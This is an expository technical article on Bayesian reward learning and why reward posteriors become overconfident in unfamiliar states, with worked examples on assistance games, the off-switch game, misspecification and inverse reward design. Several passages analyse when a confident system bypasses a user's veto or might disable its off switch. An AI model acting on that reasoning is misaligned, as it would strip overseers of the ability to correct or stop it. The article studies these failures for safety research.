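# Confident reward predictions in unfamiliar states after reward learning

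## Learning a reward from evidence, and why uncertainty about it makes a system cautious

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from evidence such as how they behave, which of two outcomes they prefer, and what scores they give. The system represents the result as a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and then chooses actions that earn as much reward as possible. Researchers turned to learned rewards because people are bad at writing reward functions by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites an example from a textbook in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

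A system that learns its reward from evidence starts out unsure what the reward is, which gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. More data reduces this uncertainty, but it can do so even for situations the data don't cover. The system then acts in those situations with unjustified confidence.

### States, policies and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as where a robot stands and what lies on the floor. In each state the system picks an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A *policy* maps states to actions. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Most models compute the reward from *features*, which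 are measured or learned properties of the state, such as the distance to a goal or whether the robot is on a rug. In the simplest models the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are the parameters the system has to learn.

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. A method that returns one best-fitting reward hides this ambiguity, whereas a Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the candidate rewards.

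### From prior to posterior

The calculation starts from a *prior* $p(r)$, which says how plausible each reward function is before any evidence comes in. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid r)$ says how probable the evidence $D$ would be if $r$ were the true reward. Bayes' theorem combines them:

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the *reward posterior*, the distribution over reward functions given the evidence. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The *hypothesis space* is the set of reward functions with nonzero prior probability. A function outside it has a prior probability of zero, so no data can raise its posterior probability above zero.

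Assumptions about people enter through the likelihood. For demonstrations the standard assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*: people mostly pick good actions, and the worse an action is, the less often they pick it. Bajgar and colleagues write it as

$$p(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return, under $r$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. If two actions differ by 1 in $Q^*$, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time and a person with $\beta = 5$ about 99% of the time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for this particular formula. It is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for someone whose choices fall short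 of the best by a set amount on average. As $\beta$ grows without limit the formula hardens into a constraint, and only rewards that rank the person's choice at least level with every alternative survive.

For comparisons the standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

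This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the reward. Developers of language models rely on it heavily. People pick the better of two responses, and a *reward model*, usually a neural network, is trained to score responses so that those picks are probable. The usual method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is maximum likelihood, which finds a single set of parameters and no posterior over them. Only reward differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot show whether the preferred response is good or just less bad than the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its scores as absolute measurements.

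Evidence of this kind accumulates quickly. Suppose the prior splits evenly between two candidate rewards. Under the first, $A$ is better than $B$ by 1, and under the second, $B$ is better than $A$ by 1. Each time the person picks $A$, the odds in favour of the first candidate grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. After five such picks the odds are 148 to 1, and after ten they are roughly 22,000 to 1. This narrowing of the posterior around a few parameter values is called *concentration*.

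### The assistance game

An assistance game specifies how a system should act while it is still unsure of the reward, which inference alone does not do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised the idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person observes the parameter that determines it. The system starts from a prior over that parameter and updates on what the person does. Because the system is scored on the person's true reward rather than its current estimate, asking a question or waiting for a correction can raise its expected score. An irreversible action has an added disadvantage, because the system loses the benefit of anything it might learn later. These behaviours follow from the objective and don't have to be programmed separately. For years researchers solved such games only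 in very simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, have since built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a study with human players, their assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building.

### Why the caution fades

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a choice between acting and waiting for a person's verdict. Suppose a digital assistant can either delete an old folder at once or show it to the user and wait for a yes or a no. Let $U$ be the value of the deletion to the user, with 0 for leaving the folder alone. The assistant's posterior for $U$ is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The user knows $U$ and says no exactly when it is negative.

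Deleting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth more, because the user's veto turns every harmful deletion into a 0. The gain from waiting is the chance that the deletion is harmful times the average harm when it is:

$$\Delta = \Pr(U < 0) \times E[-U \mid U < 0]$$

| Spread of the posterior, $\sigma$ | Chance that deletion is harmful | Average harm if it is | Gain from waiting, $\Delta$ |
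|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

The mean is the same in every row, but the gain from waiting nearly disappears as the spread shrinks. If the user is perfectly rational and answering takes no effort, the gain stays above zero as long as some doubt remains. Real questions do take effort, however. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a framework for assistants that ask clarifying questions, subtracts a penalty from the reward for the user's effort in reading a question and writing an answer. If that penalty is 0.05 here, the assistant asks when $\sigma$ is 2 or 1 and deletes without asking when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

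Fallible users make the effect stronger. A user whose errors follow a Boltzmann model would wrongly veto a deletion worth 1 about 27% of the time. Once $\sigma$ is close to zero, waiting for that user loses 0.27 on average, even if asking carries no penalty, so the best policy is to bypass the user. Sometimes this is the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

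Uncertainty about the reward makes a system that maximizes expected reward cautious only while it can still learn more. After that, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the reward was the average of its posterior. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" includes a toy problem in which a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. The mixed batch earns 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while 90 paperclips earn $90\theta$ and 90 staples earn $90(1 - \theta)$. A robot that is certain that $\theta = 0.5$ makes the mixed batch, because either alternative would earn 45. A robot that considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely does the same, since its average is also 0.5. When no more evidence can arrive, the width of the posterior matters only to a system whose decision rule gives extra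 weight to the bad cases in it.

The off-switch model is also limited, as its creators acknowledge, because the person's decision about the switch is the system's only source of information. A system with other sources might do better by disabling the switch first, learning from those sources, and then deciding.

### Certainty about parameters is not evidence about every state

In the folder example, the assistant is uncertain about the value of the specific deletion it is considering. A learned reward function, by contrast, uses the same parameters to score every state. Suppose the assistant has seen thousands of choices about temporary files and none about anything else. Those choices narrow the posterior over the reward function's weights, and the same weights then score a folder of scanned family letters. The reward functions that remain plausible are nearly identical, so they can agree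 about the letters as closely as they agree about the temporary files. The assistant then computes a small $\sigma$, and because the formula for $\Delta$ does not depend on why $\sigma$ is small, the assistant deletes the letters without asking.

To make the decision, the system needs to know its *predictive reward uncertainty*, which is the spread of the rewards that the posterior assigns to one particular state. This spread depends on the state's features as well as on the width of the posterior over parameters. The hard case is a *novel state*, one unlike those on which people gave their evidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about prediction in general. For example, a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is, and she can't learn that from the test's average reliability.

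Their survey is also a good source for the two words in its title. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance. Studying a fair coin more closely, for example, does not help anyone predict how it will land. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. In reward learning, the aleatoric part is people's inconsistency when they choose between two nearly equal options, picking one today and the other tomorrow. The epistemic part is the system's ignorance of the weights, and this part gives it a reason to ask.

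The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for too many different concepts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the uncertainty that more data would remove, fails in some cases. Some uncertainty that isn't due to chance remains however much data the system gets of the kind it already receives, but a single observation of another kind would remove it.

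The number of comparisons a system has learned from is a poor guide to what it knows about a given state. Jeon and colleagues describe a small grid world in which a robot has to learn three weights: one for avoiding a rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching a goal. A person chooses between two paths, one of which crosses the rug. The choice rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal's weight because both paths end at the goal. A million more comparisons between paths that reach the goal would leave that weight where the prior put it, while one comparison with a path that misses the goal would shift it.

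In that example the posterior at least stays wide where the evidence is uninformative, because the goal has its own weight. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish uncertainty about which hypothesis in the space fits best from uncertainty about whether the space is the right one. A reward posterior expresses only the first kind. If a robot trained on grass and dirt has no feature for lava, it has no weight for lava that could stay uncertain. Neural networks add a practical problem. Bajgar and colleagues use a network that outputs a standard deviation for any state and action, but training shapes its posterior only where there are data. They therefore recommend also training on auxiliary states, such as those the learner's own policy visits, since uncertainty estimates are most useful in the parts of the state space that the expert never covered.

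A system can safely become less cautious wherever its posterior is right. An assistant that has correctly learned how its user feels about temporary files should delete them without asking. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when the spread of its belief matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Widening the belief further strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Designers who try to make a system safe by keeping it permanently uncertain about everything therefore make it less useful.

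Confidence without evidence is damaging because a system that is wrong but sure has no reason to ask a question whose answer would correct it, as an unsure system would. The error may therefore never be corrected, and more data of the same kind may not help. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. If the robot's model of those preferences omits something she cares about, it continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

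## How a sharp posterior becomes confident about a state it has no evidence on

In a linear reward model the reward of a state $s$ is a weighted sum of its features, and every quantity that matters here has an exact formula. Write $f(s)$ for the list of features and $w$ for the list of weights:

$$r(s) = w \cdot f(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s)$$

Before any evidence arrives, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the others. People then score states, and each score is the true reward plus random noise, also with standard deviation 1. The posterior over the weights is again a normal distribution. Its covariance matrix $S$ has the variance of each weight on the diagonal, and the remaining entries show how an error in one weight goes together with an error in another. After people have scored states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

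$$S = \Big(I + \sum_{k=1}^{n} f(s_k)\, f(s_k)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the prior, and each score adds one term to the sum. As the sum grows, its inverse shrinks, but only in the directions of feature space that the scored states cover.

The reward of one particular state adds up uncertain weights multiplied by known feature values, so the usual rule for the variance of a sum gives

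$$\operatorname{Var}[r(s)] = f(s)^{\top} S\, f(s)$$

The square root of this number is the predictive reward uncertainty at $s$. The textbook chapter *Regression* derives both formulas for priors and noise of any size.

The state $s$ appears in the variance only through its features, and the formula has no term for whether people scored $s$ or anything resembling it. If the designer fixes the noise level in advance, $S$ depends on which states people scored but not on the scores they gave, so the posterior is exactly as narrow when the model fits the scores terribly as when it fits them perfectly.

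As the chapter points out, the variance grows with the size of the feature vector. Size here means distance from the zero vector, not distance from the data, and where zero lies depends on how the designer encoded the features. A state whose features are all 0 has a variance of 0 even before anyone has scored anything.

### Grass, dirt and lava

The standard example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a designer's reward function only as evidence about what she wants. An engineer expects her robot to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a terrain classifier to recognise those two and defines the reward on its output. When the robot encounters lava instead, the classifier's output is meaningless, so the reward computed from it is arbitrary.

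Suppose people score pure grass 100 times and pure dirt 100 times, with an average score of −1 for grass and 1 for dirt. The model has one feature for each of these two terrains. The matrix being inverted is then diagonal, and both diagonal entries are 101 (100 from the scores plus 1 from the prior), so each weight has a variance of 1/101. The table shows the model's predictions for different readings of lava.

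| State | Features | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (1, 0) | −0.99 | 0.10 |
| Dirt | (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Lava, read as dirt | (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Lava, read as half grass, half dirt | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Lava, read as neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Lava, with a third feature of its own | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If the perception system mistakes lava for dirt, lava gets the same reward prediction as dirt, with the same narrow spread. If the true reward of lava is −10, that prediction is off by about 110 of its standard deviations.

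The half-and-half reading is worse in one respect, because the model is more certain about lava than about either terrain it has data on. There are 100 scores each for grass and dirt and none for any mixture, yet the mixture has the smallest nonzero spread in the table. The errors in the two weights are independent, so they partly cancel in an average, and the mixture's variance is $0.25/101 + 0.25/101$, half the $1/101$ for either pure terrain. The mixture already had a smaller standard deviation under the prior, 0.71 against 1 for pure grass, and the scores shrank both by the same factor. An uncertain classifier that hedges between the known terrains therefore lowers the reward model's uncertainty.

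A robot's choice of route depends on the differences between rewards. When lava and dirt have the same features, the difference between their rewards is exactly 0 under every possible setting of the weights. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to lava and dirt being equally good, even before it receives any scores.

When lava has its own feature, its standard deviation stays at 1 because none of the 200 scores involves the third weight, so that weight's posterior equals its prior. Collecting 10,000 scores for each of the two familiar terrains lowers their standard deviation to 0.01 but doesn't change lava's. A single score for lava would lower lava's standard deviation to 0.71, and a hundred would lower it to 0.10.

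The proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* uses a very similar construction. All training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the labels in a second region all equal a hidden bit. The paper also shows that if a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from the second region, the uncertainty about that region falls, but a dataset much smaller than $1/\eta$ barely reduces it. For example, if one scored state in 10,000 is lava, a thousand scored states have a 90% chance of including no lava.

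The standard deviation of 1 is also questionable, because it is just the number the designer chose for the prior. If lava has a true reward of −10, that value lies ten standard deviations from the prior mean. Giving lava a separate feature keeps the model from becoming more confident about it without evidence, but the scores for grass and dirt can't show whether the prior was uncertain enough to begin with.

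The same problem arises when people compare pairs of states instead of giving numerical scores. Suppose the system uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a linear reward. The posterior is no longer exactly normal, but a Laplace approximation to it has the same structure as before. This approximation is a normal distribution centred on the best weights, with a width taken from the curvature of the loss there. A comparison of $A$ with $B$ adds the term $p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$ to the sum, where $d = f(A) - f(B)$ and $p$ is the predicted probability that people pick $A$. If people find grass and dirt about equally good, 100 comparisons leave each weight with a standard deviation of 0.71 but reduce the standard deviation of their difference from 1.41 to 0.20. If the system gives lava the same features as dirt, the standard deviation of the reward difference is also 0.20 between lava and grass, and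 still 0 between lava and dirt.

### When features agree in training and then part

A missing feature can remove the warning, and so can two features that carry the same information throughout training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot with two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in training. The robot later reaches lava, which one sensor reads as grass and the other reads as the target.

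Reduce this to one feature per sensor, both equal to 1 in training, and let people score such states 100 times. The covariance matrix is now

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{201}\begin{pmatrix} 101 & -100 \\ -100 & 101 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large negative entries mean that the data determine the sum of the two weights precisely, but not how that sum is divided between them. If one weight is higher than its estimate, the other is almost certainly lower by about as much. At (1, 1) these errors nearly cancel, so the variance is $2/201$ and the standard deviation is 0.10. At (1, 0), where only the first sensor fires, the second weight's error no longer offsets the first's, so the variance is $101/201$ and the standard deviation is 0.71.

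This time the uncertainty rises where it should. If the scores averaged 1, the model predicts 0.50 ± 0.71 at (1, 0), so the first sensor could account for all of the reward or none of it. More training data doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the variance at (1, 0) after $n$ scores is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, which approaches one half and never drops below it. At (1, −1), where the features have opposite values, the standard deviation stays at its prior value of 1.41.

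Something similar holds in neural networks with exact Bayesian inference. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) considers networks whose first-layer weights have independent normal priors of equal width. If all training inputs are perpendicular to some direction in the input space, the posterior over the first-layer weights along that direction is the same as the prior. This happens, for example, when two input features are always equal in training, because every training input is then perpendicular to the direction (1, −1) in those two features.

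The warning depends on the model keeping both features. Two identical columns look redundant, so an engineer might simplify them. If she deletes the second, the model predicts 0.99 ± 0.10 at (1, 0), exactly as if both sensors had fired. If she replaces the pair with its average, the model predicts 0.50 ± 0.05, which has the correct centre but only about a fourteenth of the correct spread. Neither change affects how well the model fits the training data, so she can't detect the problem from that fit. Networks that learn their own features can make the same simplification during training. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones.

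In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that this matters when a learned reward is used in a new environment. If a robot learned to bake in one kitchen and will work only there, any reward that produces the right behaviour in that kitchen will do. A new environment may offer options that never came up in training, and rewards that led to identical behaviour before can then lead to different behaviour. For transfer, it is therefore crucial that the distribution contains the true reward.

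### Concentration when every candidate is wrong

So far, some setting of the weights has matched the truth wherever people gave scores. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The posterior of a misspecified model generally still narrows at the usual rate around the least wrong hypothesis, so a narrow posterior doesn't show that any hypothesis fits.

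"Least wrong" has an exact meaning. Let $p_0$ be the true distribution of the data and $p_\theta$ the distribution that the model assigns to them under parameters $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0}{p_\theta}\right]$$

is the average amount of log-probability that the model gives away by using $p_\theta$ instead of the truth. With $n$ independent observations, the log odds between two candidates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ grow on average by $n$ times the difference between their divergences. Any fixed difference, however small, therefore produces odds that grow exponentially.

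Suppose the true reward of a state is 0.6, but the hypothesis space contains only two possible rewards, 1 and 0. With unit noise, their divergences from the truth are $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$ and $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$, so each score adds 0.1 on average to the log odds in favour of 1. After 1,000 scores, the log odds are around 100. The posterior is then almost certain that the reward is 1, which is false, because the only other hypothesis fits the scores somewhat worse.

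Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up inside a set that he called the asymptotic carrier, which may contain more than one point. When it does, the posterior may never converge. If the true reward in the example is changed to 0.5, the two candidates are equally wrong. The log odds then follow a random walk, and after 10,000 scores their typical size is 100 in one direction or the other. At almost any moment the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one of the two rewards, and over a long enough run it keeps switching between them.

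*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when a single best parameter exists, and under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, just as it would if the model were right. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) had already proved that the posterior also concentrates near the closest available distribution in models with infinitely many parameters, so even a very flexible model's posterior concentrates near a wrong distribution if the truth lies at some distance from the model. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions of the classical versions when the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters and the prior is log-concave, as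 is the case for Bradley–Terry with a linear reward and a normal prior. The theorem still needs the data to single out one best parameter, and comparisons between grass and dirt don't determine the weight on lava.

For reward learning the important part is the average in the definition of the divergence. Take a reward model with unit normal noise, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. The divergence is then half the mean squared error,

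$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{training}}\big[(r^*(s) - w \cdot f(s))^2\big]$$

and the average runs over states in the proportions in which people scored them. A state that nobody scored has a weight of zero. The posterior settles on whichever parameters do best on the training states, and how bad those parameters are elsewhere has no influence on the choice.

A posterior can have the wrong width even when it is centered on the best available parameter. Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance differs. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 3, the model's 95% intervals contain the value being estimated only about 49% of the time. If the standard deviation were below 1, the intervals would be too wide.

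### A straight line through one point

Misspecification is most harmful when the model extrapolates. Suppose a coffee robot learns how much its user values sugar. It assumes that the reward is proportional to the number of spoons $x$, so $r(x) = wx$. The prior on $w$ is again normal with standard deviation 1. The user has rated 100 cups with one spoon each, and the ratings average 1.

The posterior for $w$ is 0.990 ± 0.0995. At one spoon the model predicts 0.99 ± 0.10, which is right. At five spoons, both numbers scale up by five, and it predicts 4.95 ± 0.50. The larger spread reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not about whether the reward is linear. If the user stops noticing sugar after the first spoon, the true reward is 1, and the prediction misses by eight standard deviations. If the reward is $2x - x^2$, so that one spoon is ideal and more makes the coffee worse,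 five spoons are worth −15 and the prediction misses by forty. The model makes the same prediction in both cases because the 100 ratings are the same.

Sometimes the data show that the model's form is wrong. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fits a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 observations from a sine curve. As the sample grows, the posterior predictions concentrate around the line and the credible intervals become unreliable. An analyst can notice the problem here because the residuals are lopsided and too many observations fall outside the intervals. But the coffee robot's data all lie at $x = 1$, where the line fits as well as the true curve, so an analyst cannot use the residuals to distinguish a straight line from a parabola.

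More data of the same kind would not help. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, Jewson (2026) notes that collecting more data generally does not fix a bad model, though it does reduce the influence of a bad prior. He reviews a popular repair, raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes each observation count for less and widens the posterior. With a power of 0.1, the robot's 100 cups count as 10, and the prediction for five spoons becomes 4.55 ± 1.51, which is still 13 standard deviations from the value of −15. In the terrain example, the same repair widens the predictions for dirt and lava by the same factor, since the two have the same features. Statisticians designed the method to give intervals that correctly reflect uncertainty about the best available parameter, and it does not address whether that parameter applies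 to a new state.

The likelihood can also be wrong about how people's words and choices reflect their preferences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A learning method that trusts her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, while one that trusts her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is confidently wrong. Combining the two sources with Bayes' theorem doesn't easily solve this, because the product of two conflicting likelihoods is tiny everywhere and has to be rescaled. If one source puts the difference in value between toast and cake at 1 ± 0.1 and the other puts it at −1 ± 0.1, the combined estimate under a flat prior is 0 ± 0.07, which is narrower than either source's estimate and centered on a value far outside both sources' ranges.

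### Three separate causes

Unjustified confidence about the reward in a novel state can come from a missing feature, a wrong functional form or a poor approximation to the posterior. All three make the estimated uncertainty too small, but they require different remedies.

When a feature is missing, the model receives the same input for two states that differ in a way people care about. No function of that input can distinguish the states, so neither a more flexible reward function nor better inference helps. The system needs another measurement, or needs to use one it currently discards. In the terrain example, adding the third feature raised the standard deviation for lava from 0.10 to 1 without any new scores.

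A wrong functional form can make a prediction confidently wrong even when the model has every relevant feature. The coffee robot knows the number of spoons, but its model can only fit a straight line. If the designer adds $x^2$ as a second feature, with the same prior on its weight, every cup with one spoon has the features (1, 1), so the calculation for the two sensors applies unchanged. At five spoons the features are (5, 25), and the prediction becomes 14.9 ± 14.2. Its centre is further than before from the true value of −15, but the true value is now about two standard deviations away instead of forty. In a more severe example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a linear reward could probably not represent what the engineer wants at all if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values.

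Estimates of epistemic uncertainty usually leave out the error that comes from the model's assumed form. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that such estimates are fundamentally incomplete, starts from the classical split of expected squared error into noise, variance and squared bias. The estimates include the variance but omit the bias. For the straight line at five spoons, when the truth is $2x - x^2$, the variance is 0.25 and the squared bias is about 398. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also separates bias due to a misspecified model from scatter due to limited data and imperfect training, because the scatter vanishes with unlimited data and ideal optimisation while the bias persists. It lists domain shift, where the new inputs come from a different process than the training data, as a separate source of uncertainty.

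A poor approximation can hide uncertainty that the model and data support. Exact posteriors can't be computed for large networks, so practitioners often use variational inference, which picks the closest member of a convenient family of distributions. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that, under misspecification, the variational posterior centres on the same Kullback–Leibler-closest value as the exact one. Its width can still be badly wrong. The most convenient family treats all weights as independent. Fitting such a distribution to the two-sensor posterior by the usual criterion gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10 and removes the negative correlation between them.

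| State | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors fire, as in training, (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Only the first sensor fires, (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The approximation makes the spread slightly too large on the familiar state and seven times too small on the novel one, so the familiar state ends up with the larger spread. A system that asks for help whenever the spread is large would ask about the state it has seen a hundred times and go ahead on the one it has never seen. Inference that keeps the correlation recovers the 0.71 from the same 100 scores, so no new features or data are needed here.

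## The view that faithful inference over enough possible rewards suffices

In two of the earlier examples, the spread at the novel state stayed wide without any special precaution. Lava with its own feature kept its prior standard deviation of 1 however many scores people gave to grass and dirt, and the state where only one of two sensors fired kept a standard deviation of 0.71. Both models had the features they needed, and both posteriors were exact. Some researchers generalise from cases like these, arguing that if the hypothesis space contains enough reward functions and the system computes the posterior faithfully, states without evidence will stay uncertain automatically. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) give this as a main reason to want a posterior, since it shows which parts of the state space nothing can be said about because they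 contain no demonstrations.

A simple theorem supports the view. Suppose someone draws the true reward function at random from the prior, people produce evidence $D$ exactly as the likelihood describes, and the system computes the exact posterior. For any state $s$, let $C(D)$ be an interval that contains 90% of the posterior probability for $r(s)$. Then

$$\Pr\big(r(s) \in C(D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\Pr(r(s) \in C(D) \mid D)\big] = 0.9$$

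The first step averages over all the evidence that people might have produced, and the second follows from the definition of $C(D)$. The derivation doesn't require $s$ to resemble any state in $D$, so the intervals are right 90% of the time both for familiar states and for states that nobody has visited.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to rewards that a designer writes by hand. The engineer in the terrain example wrote a reward that covers grass and dirt but omits lava. A robot that takes this reward literally gives lava a weight of zero and so treats it as neutral. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are,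 because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

The central assumption is that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the training environment. To turn this into a likelihood, take a proxy with weights $\tilde w$ and let the robot plan with it in the training environment. Record the average feature counts $\tilde\phi$ of the resulting routes, such as how many dirt cells they cross. If the true weights are $w$, this behaviour is worth $w \cdot \tilde\phi$, and the designer picks the proxy with probability

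$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)\, d\tilde w$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with $\beta$ measuring how good the person is at designing rewards. The integral runs over every proxy she could have written, each with its own feature counts. Multiplying by the prior $P(w)$ and rescaling gives the posterior over true rewards.

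Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target, one across four dirt cells and a shortcut across two grass cells. The designer has two proxies to choose from, one leading to each route, and picks the one that sends the robot over dirt. Under a candidate reward of −0.1 per dirt cell and −0.5 per grass cell, the dirt route totals −0.4 and the shortcut −1. With $\beta = 5$, she would pick the dirt proxy 95% of the time. Under a second candidate, −0.1 per cell on either terrain, the shortcut is better, and she would pick the dirt proxy only 27% of the time. Her choice multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by about 3.5.

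We can also give the first candidate a weight for lava. Neither route crosses lava, so the lava feature count is zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$. The probability of the designer's choice is therefore 95% whether lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, and the zero she wrote does not affect it.

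Most Bayesian calculations can ignore the normalising constant because it is the same for every hypothesis, but $\tilde Z(w)$ depends on $w$. In the example, both routes end at the same target cell. A higher weight on the target raises the numerator for both, so without $\tilde Z(w)$ the posterior would favour ever higher target weights, even though the designer's choice gives no information about that weight. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ cancels this effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same constants to the features of every route leaves the posterior unchanged.

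Each term in $\tilde Z(w)$ requires solving a planning problem, and the number of possible proxies is huge or infinite, so the authors use two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies,

$$\hat Z(w) = \sum_i \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ holds the feature counts that proxy $i$ produces. They found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself in the sample. The other approximation integrates over routes $\xi$ instead of proxies:

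$$Z(w) = \Big(\int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\Big)^{\beta}$$

This turns the task into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the proxy reward in the training environment, then learns from the resulting behavior as if it had watched an expert demonstrate it $\beta$ times. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger $\beta$ is.

### Lavaland

The method was tested in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared how often robots entered lava when they followed the proxy literally and when they inferred a posterior over possible rewards, then planned for the worst reward in a sample from it.

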